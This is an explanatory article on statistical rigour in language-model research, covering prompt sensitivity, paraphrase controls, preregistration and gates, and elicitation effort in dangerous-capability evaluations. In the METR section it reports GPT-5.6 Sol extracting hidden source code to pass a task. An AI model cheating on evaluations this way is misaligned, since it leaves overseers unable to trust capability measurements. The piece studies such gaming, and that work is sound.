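The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. The smallest model was hardly better than random labels on this measure. Random labels seldom produce false positives, because random mistakes affect both groups of texts equally. GPT-4o's much higher false positive rate suggests that its mistakes often affect one group more than the other.

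Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A difference with p = 0.06 on the original labels counts as "no effect", so a few changed labels can turn it into a false positive. False positives were most common in such borderline cases, at a rate close to 70%, but they also occurred far from the significance threshold.

A researcher who searched for a false positive would usually find one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. Limiting the search to the seven best models reduced this to 69.7%.

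Baumann and colleagues found that the type of prompt, such as detailed or brief, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. No type was much safer on average, but a change of wording can still change a particular result in either direction. Writing better prompts is therefore a poor defence. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. They also found that using 100 human labels, without any model labels, kept false positives to around 10%.

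### Twenty-six variations on a safety test

Wording can also affect tests of how a model behaves. In an informal five-day project in 2026, a small team varied the prompts in three safety evaluations and ran them on 14 models. The evaluations tested honesty, attempts to persuade the user and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the prompts, from typos and formatting changes to differences in tone, and other language models scored the answers.

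The team expected larger models to be less affected, and changes of tone to matter more than typos. Neither pattern appeared, but the test was too small to rule either out. It used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, with 20 runs of each original and four of each variation. On the honesty test, a model gave eight answers per variation. If its true rate of honest answers were 50%, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so floor and ceiling effects could have hidden differences.

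One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, did consistently make models more sycophantic, especially weaker ones. The team rightly warned that this result might be cherry-picked. With 26 variations and three evaluations, there are 78 possible comparisons, and about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The team also compared how much each model changed between wordings with how much it changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. On the sycophancy test, almost every model changed more between wordings. The result was less clear on the other two tests. This comparison can show that wording matters, but showing that hypothetical framing matters more than any other rewording requires a different control.

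### The paraphrase control

Researchers often test for bias by changing one detail of a prompt. For example, they might change the patient's gender in medical questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis, and count how often the model's answer changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 919 questions and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question instead changed 14.1%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. It is still worrying that a harmless rewording changed about one answer in seven.

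The paraphrase control makes this comparison routine. An effect of changed wording counts only if it exceeds the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning:

Excess effect = share of answers changed by the edit − share changed by a paraphrase of the same size

Larger rewordings of a prompt change more answers. On one medical question, paraphrases that replaced 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that replaced 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit they were testing.

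They applied the control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, and all five involved colourful language on the smaller of two models. The results also show that repeating the same prompt is too weak a control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase.

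Comparing against paraphrases can detect an effect when there is one. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. Four of their five measures showed no effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

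A model may still be biased even if its result fails the control. On the medical questions, a larger DeepSeek model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038). The study of writing style used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed effects of this size. Some paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict.

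Counting changed answers can also hide a bias that runs in one direction. Suppose a model labels 100 biographies as professor or nurse. A paraphrase moves seven from professor to nurse and seven the other way, while changing the men to women moves 14 from professor to nurse. Both edits change 14% of the answers, but only the second shows a bias. When Yang and colleagues tested for direction with real biographies, changing a biography to female lowered the model's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although it changed less than 1% more answers than a paraphrase did.

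### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

The paraphrase control shows whether one wording has a special effect, but it doesn't stop a researcher from trying many wordings and reporting one. Ordinary pre-registration is a weak remedy because it relies on the data not existing yet. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting anyone can't know how the participants will answer, but a researcher who uses a released language model can try 50 prompts, find one that works, register it as her plan and present a second run as the first. At a temperature of zero, she will probably get almost the same answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that extra runs are so cheap that this kind of searching can become "routine and largely invisible".

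Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing condition. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher settles her prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as she likes.
2. She registers them publicly, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
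3. She waits for the first eligible model released after that date.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It can name companies and set requirements such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the true share should be zero. The researchers counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs. A hack in this task was choosing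 the second day at least 53% of the time.

The study tested 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed the prompt, for example by asking the model to consider evidence for the desired answer or by describing the diet intervention as promising. Others changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. Fourteen of the models were released before the study's own registration on 25 March 2026, and six after it.

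A configuration that produced a hack on one model usually failed to produce one on the next model released. This happened in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). In the prospective test, the next model was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven configurations that had produced hacks on the previous model failed to produce one on Grok.

### How much of this was luck?

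For the diaries, chance explains these figures almost as well as the idea that a misleading prompt seldom works on the next model. If a model guessed on all 100 pairs, it would have a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times. A second model that also guessed would then fail to repeat the hack 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues report. With 11 independent sets of guesses, the chance of at least one hack would be 98%, even without a misleading prompt.

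In their published results, after a configuration produced a hack on one model, the next model also produced one in 12 of 44 cases (27%). After a configuration failed to produce a hack, the next model produced one in 31 of 129 cases (24%). Knowing whether one model had produced a hack therefore gave almost no help in predicting whether the next would.

Thomas and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that the protocol still blocked most hacks unless the threshold was very low. This too would be expected by chance, as the counts below from their results show.

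| Threshold for a hack | Chance of reaching it by guessing | Runs that reached it, out of 184 | Blocked on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 31% | 44 | 32 of 44 |
| 55% | 18% | 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 57% | 10% | 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 59% | 4% | 2 | 2 of 2 |

A higher threshold selects luckier runs, so regression to the mean is stronger. The 59% threshold corresponds to a significance test at the 5% level. Only two runs reached it, so the diary task contains very little p-hacking in the usual sense.

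Two of the configurations show how much scores vary without a meaningful change. They used the same prompt at a temperature of zero and differed only in top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. At that temperature a model always picks the most likely token, so top-p should make no difference. Yet the largest gap between a model's two scores was nearly four points, more than the three-point difference from the true rate that counts as a hack. Four of 18 models produced a hack under one of these configurations but not the other.

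The review results are better evidence that some prompts mislead more than one model. A prompt that produced a hack on one model also produced one on the next model in 26% of cases, compared with 10% for a prompt that had failed. One prompt, which described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases, produced hacks on five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.4, before failing on GPT-5.5. The main analysis counts four of these five hacks as blocked because the next release came from another company. If only OpenAI models had been eligible, those four would have carried over to the next model. This is why it matters to register models from several companies, as Thomas and colleagues recommend.

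The prospective result adds little. With seven cases, the 95% interval for the blocked share runs from about 49% to 97%. Six of the seven were diary hacks, and guessing would block at least five of six about 40% of the time.

The protocol is still useful, since any independent second test removes most lucky results. But testing the same model on a set of untouched diary pairs might have blocked just as many hacks. Thomas and colleagues did not make that comparison for the tasks without an effect. If the two methods performed equally well, testing on the next model would still have an advantage, because readers can check its release date but cannot check that a researcher left her reserve data alone.

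Thomas and colleagues also tested true effects by resampling the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them. Effects that one model detected appeared again about as often on the next model as on a rerun of the same one. This suggests that changing models loses little power, but the 53% threshold makes detection easy. Suppose the true rate is 60% and a perfectly accurate model judges 100 random pairs. It will find the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs about 94% of the time, but in at least 59% of them only about 62% of the time. A researcher who wanted ordinary protection against false positives would need more pairs.

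### Waiting for a model and discarding one

Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days. That is a short delay for most studies, but the longest gap was seven weeks. A narrower rule means a longer wait, and if only Google's models were eligible, she could have waited three months. She would also wait longer if companies slowed their releases.

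Waiting without registering would not have the same benefit. Four of the six later models produced a hack under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher could have found a hack by searching through the configurations. Even with registration, a researcher could cheat by registering many configurations and reporting only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries can block near-duplicates and make plans public after a set period.

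More basically, the protocol only suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, where any good model will do. If the question is whether GPT-5.4 itself is sycophantic, a researcher can't answer it by testing Grok 4.20 and needs other safeguards, such as reserved prompts and a paraphrase control.

The next model may also fail to give usable answers. Thomas and colleagues rerun each invalid output once and drop the item if it fails again. If more than half of a model's outputs are invalid, they discard its results and move on to the next model. Fixing this rule in advance stops a researcher from rejecting a model because she dislikes its answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task, which could have ended a study that had no such rule.

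However, the 50% limit is too lenient. The highest diary score, 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, must represent 39 of 62 valid answers, with 38 pairs missing. With valid answers for all 100 pairs, the score could have been anywhere from 39% to 77%. A researcher could also exploit the rule by choosing settings she knows will make one company's models fail. Three of the four Grok models gave no usable results at the high temperature setting, so registering that setting would probably have steered the test towards another company. A stricter limit on invalid answers and a format that every eligible company's current models can handle would make both problems less likely.

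## Studies that fixed their gates in advance

Several studies from 2026 set gates or stopping rules before running their main experiments. In some, the results failed the gate or the hypotheses failed, and the researchers had to decide whether to follow their own rule. Most of these papers are preprints and many have a single author, so few outsiders have checked them.

### One study in three stages

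Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether a model represents an operation such as "next item" in a form that carries over from numbers to letters. The numbers run from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p, and both sequences wrap around at the end, so they have the same structure.

Shan records the model's internal activity when it has to give the number after 3, and again when it has to give the number before 3. She subtracts the first recording from the second, which should leave the change from "next" to "previous". She then adds this difference to the model's activity while it works out the letter after i. The answer is normally j, but if the difference carries the operation, the model should move towards h, the letter before i. She pairs 3 with i rather than with d, the letter in the same position, so a difference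 that carried only the answer 2 would push the model towards c instead.

The first stage was a capability check on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It gave the right answer in the exact form required 91.5% of the time and passed nine of ten task families, so the study could continue. This was good evidence that the tasks and measurements were workable, but weak evidence about the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Shan used from then on.

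In the second stage, she screened the larger model on 720 prompts about three sequences and three operations. The model answered 60.6% of them exactly right and passed in 11 of 36 categories. This did not meet the gate, so she ended the stage without running the planned causal test.

The third stage was a redesigned study in which each candidate had its own gate. Each of the 36 candidates combined one of two prompt wordings, one of three pairs of sequences (numbers, letters and four-digit binary strings) and one of six changes between the operations "next", "previous" and "mirror image". A candidate was eligible only if the model, without any intervention, answered at least 14 of 16 questions exactly for both operations in both sequences.

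This gate is demanding. A model that is right 60% of the time would get at least 14 out of 16 only about 2% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass one set of questions 79% of the time, but all four only 39% of the time if the sets were independent. The gate may therefore have excluded some candidates that the model could handle well.

Shan split the data in two. On the first split, she searched all 28 layers for a range where the added difference had a strong effect and the model had not yet begun to settle on an answer. She chose layers 20 and 21 (counting from zero) for every candidate, and fixed them before she had access to the second split. Five of the twelve eligible candidates passed on the first split, and three of the six eligible passed on the second.

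A candidate had to pass on 12 measures, including comparisons with random differences and with differences for the wrong operation. Its p-value was the largest of the 12. Shan then applied the Holm correction across all 36 candidates, giving each ineligible one a p-value of 1. The last column below shows the result of correcting for only the six eligible candidates.

| Eligible candidate on the second split | Passed the first split | p-value | Corrected for 36 | Corrected for 6 |
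|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and letters, next to previous, explicit wording | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Numbers and letters, next to previous, shorter wording | No | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Binary and numbers, next to mirror, shorter wording | No | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Numbers and letters, previous to next, explicit wording | Yes | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Binary and numbers, mirror to next, shorter wording | Yes | 0.011 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
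| Numbers and letters, previous to next, shorter wording | No | 0.068 | 1 | 0.07 |

Only the first candidate passed both splits. Two others passed the first split but missed the 0.05 threshold on the second after a correction for 36 tests. They would have passed with a correction for six. The eligibility check used only runs without an intervention, so correcting for six would probably also have been valid. Shan may have lost two findings by correcting for 36, but doing so stops a researcher from weakening the correction by letting more candidates become ineligible.

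The second candidate had a slightly smaller p-value than the survivor, but Shan makes no claim about it because it had not passed the first split. Without the requirement to pass the first split, a researcher could easily have presented it as the main result.

For the surviving candidate, the added difference produced 55% (95% interval 46% to 65%) of the change that occurs when the model is asked for the previous item. Differences for the wrong operation produced about 29%, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Shan repeated this test with a second software library and got identical figures. This is a good check of the code, but it adds no evidence about the effect, because the model and prompts were the same.

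### Redesigning after a closed gate

Shan reached her causal test only after a redesign. The redesign was mostly not a search for a causal effect, though it looks a little like the searches that stopping rules are supposed to limit. The closed gate measured whether the model could answer questions without an intervention, and neither of the first two stages included a causal test. She could learn from those stages how to make the tasks easier for the model, but not which design would give a positive effect.

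The false-positive rate depends on how many causal tests a researcher runs, not on how many gates close before them. If she redesigns twice after closed gates and then runs one causal test at the 5% level, the rate is still 5%. If she runs a causal test on all three designs and reports the best result, it is about 14%.

However, the redesign was a search for tasks the model could do, and a researcher who keeps rewording questions until a model gets 14 out of 16 will eventually get that score by luck. Shan guarded against this by checking eligibility again on the second split, where the number of eligible candidates fell from 12 to 6. Two of the five candidates that had passed the first split were no longer eligible, so passing once was not strong evidence that the model had mastered a task.

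Redesigning also narrows the conclusion to a task and wording that the model handles well. Readers need to know that the gate closed to see how selective that is. Shan reports this, but the details of her engineering failures are in a private record, so readers cannot check how many versions she tried or whether she saw any causal results along the way. A plan that allows a fixed number of redesigns, each with new questions for the gate, would make the selection easier to judge.

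### When the rule gives an unwelcome answer

A closed gate can also end the most interesting part of a project. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether steering strengths chosen in ordinary chat also work when a model acts as an agent, using tools over several steps. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity to change its behaviour, and researchers usually choose the pattern's strength in chat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern reached half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. For one pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 33.0 and 20.6.

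To test whether the agent's format instructions cause this shift, Pinto designed another experiment that would change those instructions and keep the task information the same. He first ran a gate, which needed no text generation and cost nothing, to see whether the planned measurement could give a usable ranking. The measurement failed in all six combinations of model family and measurement window, so his planning software did not launch the experiment.

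Pinto therefore presents the work as a measurement of the shift, without a tested cause. This weakens the paper, but the full experiment would have cost money and could not have answered the question. The gate was also useful because a placebo, an edit with no content, let Pinto tell in all six cases whether his reference set was inadequate or the real edit had removed information.

A failed hypothesis need not end a project if the plan covers that case. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) investigated how a model's confidence changes when a user pushes back on its answer. The pilot plan contained two hypotheses. The first was that misleading persuasion would raise the model's stated confidence but not the reading from a probe of its internal activity. Stated confidence instead fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second was that the probe would predict correct answers better than stated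 confidence did. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and it missed both thresholds Tran had set.

Tran followed the plan for this outcome, which was to continue with no surviving hypothesis. Tran labelled every later result exploratory, except those from two studies with their own pre-registrations.

Some of the exploratory results are too large to be luck. With one model and 200 trivia questions, asking again corrected no wrong answers, while telling the model the right answer corrected 65. Other results were fragile. When a model kept a wrong answer, the probe's reading rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had fitted the probe on the same questions. On questions not used for fitting, the rise was clear in only two of six models.

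The later registered studies tested whether a model can correct a persistent error when nobody gives it the answer. A message that corrected at least 15% of such errors would count against the claim that models cannot do this. Every observed rate was below 15%, but this rule is much weaker than an equivalence test. Some groups had only about 60 errors. With 61 errors, a message with a true success rate of 15% would have an observed rate below 15% more than half the time. Tran recognised this problem and later ran a larger test, with about 300 errors per model, which ruled out a rate of 15% for every kind of message except one.

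### Could the gate have closed?

A stop rule that never triggers is useful only if it could have triggered. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything helpful. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. The researchers then made the software force an answer once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. They had registered a stop rule that required them to withdraw the claim about this intervention if their first hypothesis failed for two of the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

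The rule did not trigger. Average success rose from 19.2% to 23.7% in one of these models, from 26.3% to 32.8% in another and from 44.8% to 47.4% in the third. If forcing an answer had made no difference, and the three tests were independent with a 5% false-positive rate, the researchers would have kept the claim less than 1% of the time. With an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in each model, they would have had to withdraw a true claim about 10% of the time. These figures are rough because the models answered the same questions, but the rule clearly could have triggered.

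In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether models can judge when a reusable tool is worth building. A model sees 60 maths problems of eight types and may build up to three tools, each of which solves all later problems of its type. Three of the types make up about 85% of the problems. Wang and Xu calculate that waiting until a type comes up again before building its tool earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building at first sight.

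In the simplest version, coloured balls replace the maths problems and the model only has to say which colours to keep. This is a baseline check because the sequence and the best policy are the same as in the full version. The table gives the share of choices each model made at first sight, where lower is better.

| Version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
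| Coloured balls | 28% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| Maths problems, no code | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Code required but not marked | 99% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| Working scripts | 100% | 99% | 88% | 100% |

Wang and Xu evaluated the two GPT models under a competence gate they registered in advance. All four models usually waited in the first version, so a failure to understand the principle does not explain why they act too soon with scripts. The second row is an even better baseline because the model replies with a tool call, as it does in the versions with code.

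In the check, another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, made 74% of its choices at first sight even with the coloured balls, before extra training. If it also builds scripts too early, there is no reason to think that writing code suppressed a skill it would otherwise have used.

A programming error can also keep a gate from stopping a study. Pinto checked 299 registered decision rules against every label his analysis code could produce. In a study he had already finished, he found two rules for which the code could produce neither registered outcome. He wrote the missing code and both predictions were correct, but by then he had seen the data. An earlier version of his checker had been so permissive that it found no problems. Running the analysis on invented data that should fail each gate would reveal such errors before the experiment begins.

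### Departures from the plan

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, studied versions of two open models, Gemma and Qwen, that had been altered to stop refusing requests. To find out whether the alteration changed anything else, he had the original and altered models predict whether Polish stocks would rise or fall. He planned to start with 20 large companies and add 40 medium-sized ones only if the first phase showed an effect on at least one of three main measures.

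The altered models predicted more rises, and Fafuła ran the second phase. He later found that the software had garbled the altered Gemma model's instructions, so he discarded that run and collected the data again. His decision to open the gate had therefore been based partly on the discarded data. In the clean data, the altered Gemma predicted rises 14.3 percentage points more often for the same 20 companies, so the gate would have opened anyway. If the clean data had shown no effect on any measure, the second phase would have been an extra search that the plan did not allow.

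Only one of his three registered predictions survived as a confirmatory result.

| Prediction for the altered models | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| They predict more rises | 12.2 points more for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen | Confirmed |
| They less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower | Hardly any model ever did: at most 0.2% of decisions | Not confirmed |
| They use fewer words of doubt | The result depends on the word list, which he had not fixed in advance | Exploratory |

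The second prediction ran into a floor effect that a short pilot with the original models would have revealed. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a limit of 0.60, and the altered Gemma fell below it more often than the original (30% against 16%), the opposite of his prediction. The third prediction shows why a scoring rule should be recorded and dated before the results are known. The altered Gemma expressed less doubt than the original when Fafuła counted only words such as "risk" and "uncertainty", but more when he added words such as "although" and "but". He reports both versions and lists every departure from the plan.

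Other departures affect how strongly the evidence supports a result. Two of Pinto's registered plans excluded steering strengths above the level at which measurements become unreliable, but his main analysis included them. This matters for his claim that the shift between chat and agent goes in different directions in different models, because only Llama needed a clearly higher strength as an agent. In the main analysis, its shift was 1.0, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.3. With the unreliable strengths excluded, the shift was 1.4, but the interval ran from just below zero to 1.6.

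Zhang and colleagues found a fault in their registered measure of whether agents stop because of the evidence: a simulated agent that stopped by the clock also scored well. They devised a better measure, but because they had already seen results on the same questions, they registered it as their main measure and tested its predictions on 300 fresh questions. All nineteen tests passed. This is probably the best way to repair a registered plan. A less reassuring amendment widened the margin for calling one method "no worse" than another from 2 points to 5. They made that change before the runs it governed, but the new margin is larger than the 2.6-point gain one model got from being forced to answer.

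Wang and Xu registered a rule that a model's judgment breaks down at the first step between neighbouring versions where choices at first sight increase by at least 30 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they increase by 39 points from maths problems without code to the version with unmarked code, so the breakdown is there under the rule as stated. Wang and Xu place it at working scripts instead, possibly because the comparison they had planned for the GPT models was between coloured balls and unmarked code, where the increase is only 15 points. Researchers should specify in a registered rule which comparison counts if they later add a version in between.

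Outsiders can check some of these records more fully than others. Pinto released his register with his code, and Tran includes the registered plans in the supplementary material. Zhang and colleagues did not deposit their plan with an outside registry, and Shan's record is private, so readers have to trust that these plans were made in advance.

### Gates on the size of an effect

Most of the gates so far concern competence or data quality. Fafuła's gate instead required an effect, and results that pass this kind of gate are exaggerated on average because of regression to the mean.

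Suppose a researcher tests hints that might improve a model's accuracy. She uses 200 problems with the hint and 200 without, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. She keeps only hints that raise the measured accuracy by at least 10 points.

| True effect of the hint | Chance of passing the gate | Average measured effect among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 12.6 points |
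| 10 points | 50% | 14.0 points |
| 15 points | 84% | 16.4 points |
| 20 points | 98% | 20.3 points |

A hint with a true effect of 5 points passes the threshold about one time in six, and when it does, its measured effect is two and a half times the true one. This exaggeration nearly disappears when the true effect is far above the threshold.

Picking out the most striking of several results has the same problem, as Reynolds (2026) illustrates in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*. The paper's 18-item benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish an instruction it should follow from one it is only reading, for example in a quoted web page. Reynolds also compared an AI judge's labels with his own across six types of label, and one effect stood out. When he estimated the effects together, using a method that pulls extreme and uncertain results towards the average, that effect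 shrank much of the way to the average and its interval now included zero. If a gate had let through only that effect, readers would have seen only the exaggerated figure.

Gates on data quality avoid this bias when they do not depend on the effect. Reynolds used a program to check that each item had the required labels, and left one pair of prompts out of the paired scoring because the two differed in more than the intended way. Tran set a minimum standard for an AI judge, and kept a simpler scoring rule as the main one when the judge fell short. A positive control in a separate task avoids the bias for the same reason. A baseline check also avoids it, unless the baseline score is used to calculate the effect. If the effect is a drop from that score, the researcher needs a second baseline run, as she does after screening single questions.

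An effect gate also does no harm if it only decides whether to collect new data and the estimate uses only those data. Fafuła's second phase gives such an estimate. In that phase, the altered Gemma predicted rises 11.1 points more often than the original, compared with 14.3 in the first phase. For Qwen, the difference grew from 5.7 to 8.2 points, so the first phase had not consistently exaggerated the effect. His headline figures of 12.2 and 7.4 combine both phases.

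Shan's 55% comes from new data, but she could claim it only if it passed a second effect gate on those data. This selection probably exaggerates the figure only slightly, because even the survivor's weakest measure was well beyond the threshold. An estimate free of this selection would need a third set of prompts and a commitment to report the result whether or not it is significant.

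## Null results in tests for dangerous capabilities

Gates and stopping rules mostly guard against false findings. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, worry more about missing an ability the model has.

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts to get a model to break into a practice server, and with one of them the model gets in and copies out a 30-character random password. The model could not have produced that password by chance, so this one success shows that it can break in, no matter how many prompts she tried. By contrast, when a researcher searches prompts for a small change in accuracy, one positive result is often noise. The evaluator should try many prompts, because an attacker would too. If none works, she can conclude only that she did not find the ability with that much effort.

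### Genuine successes and success rates

Passing a test shows that a model has a capability only if the success is genuine, since a model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing and a harder task by cheating. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Cheating shows that a model can find and exploit bugs, which may also be dangerous, but it is not evidence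 that the model can do the intended task.

Searching for the best prompt also biases estimates of how often a model succeeds. Suppose each of the 50 prompts has a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each one ten times. She will see about 50 successes, enough to show that the model can do the task. But the best prompt will almost certainly have worked at least three times in ten, and nearly half the time at least four. If she reports a success rate of 40%, she overstates the true rate fourfold. To estimate the rate, she has to run the chosen prompt on fresh tasks.

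METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, contains both kinds of claim. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. To check that the tests could measure a much longer horizon, METR also calculated one for a hypothetical "composite" agent that does as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The result was about 10 hours. METR warns that this figure is biased upwards because it uses the result from whichever agent was luckiest on each task, but the check depends mainly on some agent having solved the longer tasks.

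### METR's elicitation guidelines

Since the meaning of a null result depends on the effort behind it, evaluators need a standard for effort. In 2024, METR published guidelines that use two sets of tasks. Evaluators try to improve the model's performance on a development set, and then take its score from a separate test set. The procedure works as follows:

1. The evaluators give the model at least basic fine-tuning (extra training) for following instructions and using tools, and the best available software for acting as an agent. It should handle basic tasks at least as well as earlier models.
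2. They run it on the development set and sort its failures by cause.
3. They fix the most important causes and run it again. They may stop when no easily fixable failures remain and they have addressed every other major type. They may also stop once they have addressed the five biggest causes, if new types keep appearing.
4. They run the test set, correct the easily fixable failures and let the others stand.
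5. They look for warning signs, such as failures on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation, or a much higher score on the development set than on the test set.
6. They check the procedure on a reference model whose abilities they already know. In their report they explain why each test run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

The guidelines divide failures into three types.

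| Type of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the software cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Count it as a failure |
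| Tradeoff: a fix that helps here may do harm elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a general fix, or decide to correct each case by hand | Count it as a failure, unless the evaluators decided to correct such cases by hand |

An attacker could probably remove a refusal with a little training, but could not teach the model a technical field as easily. METR counts a failure that comes from a model's habits as "spurious" if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and the model keeps making it in the same direction.

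Counting a refusal as a success is a cautious assumption, because nobody has seen the model do the task. A score that includes such runs helps estimate the worst case, but it does not prove that the model has the ability or measure how often it would succeed.

Evaluators could also manipulate the score by choosing which failures to call spurious. The guidelines therefore let an outsider review the failed runs. Under the guidelines, a score that drops significantly after evaluators remove or repeat runs is evidence of gaming. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure behave as expected.

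The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist with similar aims. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and share both positive and negative results.

### Effort budgets as stopping rules

METR's rule about the five biggest causes is a stopping rule that guards against stopping too soon. Stopping rules in ordinary experiments keep researchers who hope for an effect from searching too long, but a company that hopes to release a model is tempted to stop early, because a null result makes the release easier to justify. An effort budget fixed in advance therefore has to set a minimum. It can specify how many prompts and tools the evaluators will try, how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it may use per attempt, and what the evaluators will report if nothing works.

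Token limits have often been too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a larger exercise on a practice network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have seen no model complete the exercise, and readers who did not know the limit could have mistaken this for inability. AISI and the company Irregular also found substantial gains from larger budgets in a joint project on cyber tests.

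Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by seeing whether the score has stopped rising. AISI treats a score that is still rising at the cut-off as a lower bound, and it is developing "minimum informative budgets" based on whether extra tokens still let the model solve harder tasks. It also reports reach (the hardest tasks a model can solve) separately from reliability (how consistently the model solves them).

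METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar check. Claude Opus 4.5's score had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so the experimenter raised the token limit to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. The experimenter also tried the agent software that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, which did no better than METR's.

A score that levels off with more tokens might still rise with a better tool. Evaluators can also build the check for levelling off into the budget, for example by quadrupling the token limit whenever the last doubling raised the score, up to a stated maximum.

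The number of attempts matters too. By the formula for zero successes, 100 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the attacker's chance is at most 10%, the evaluator would have to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker and fail every time.

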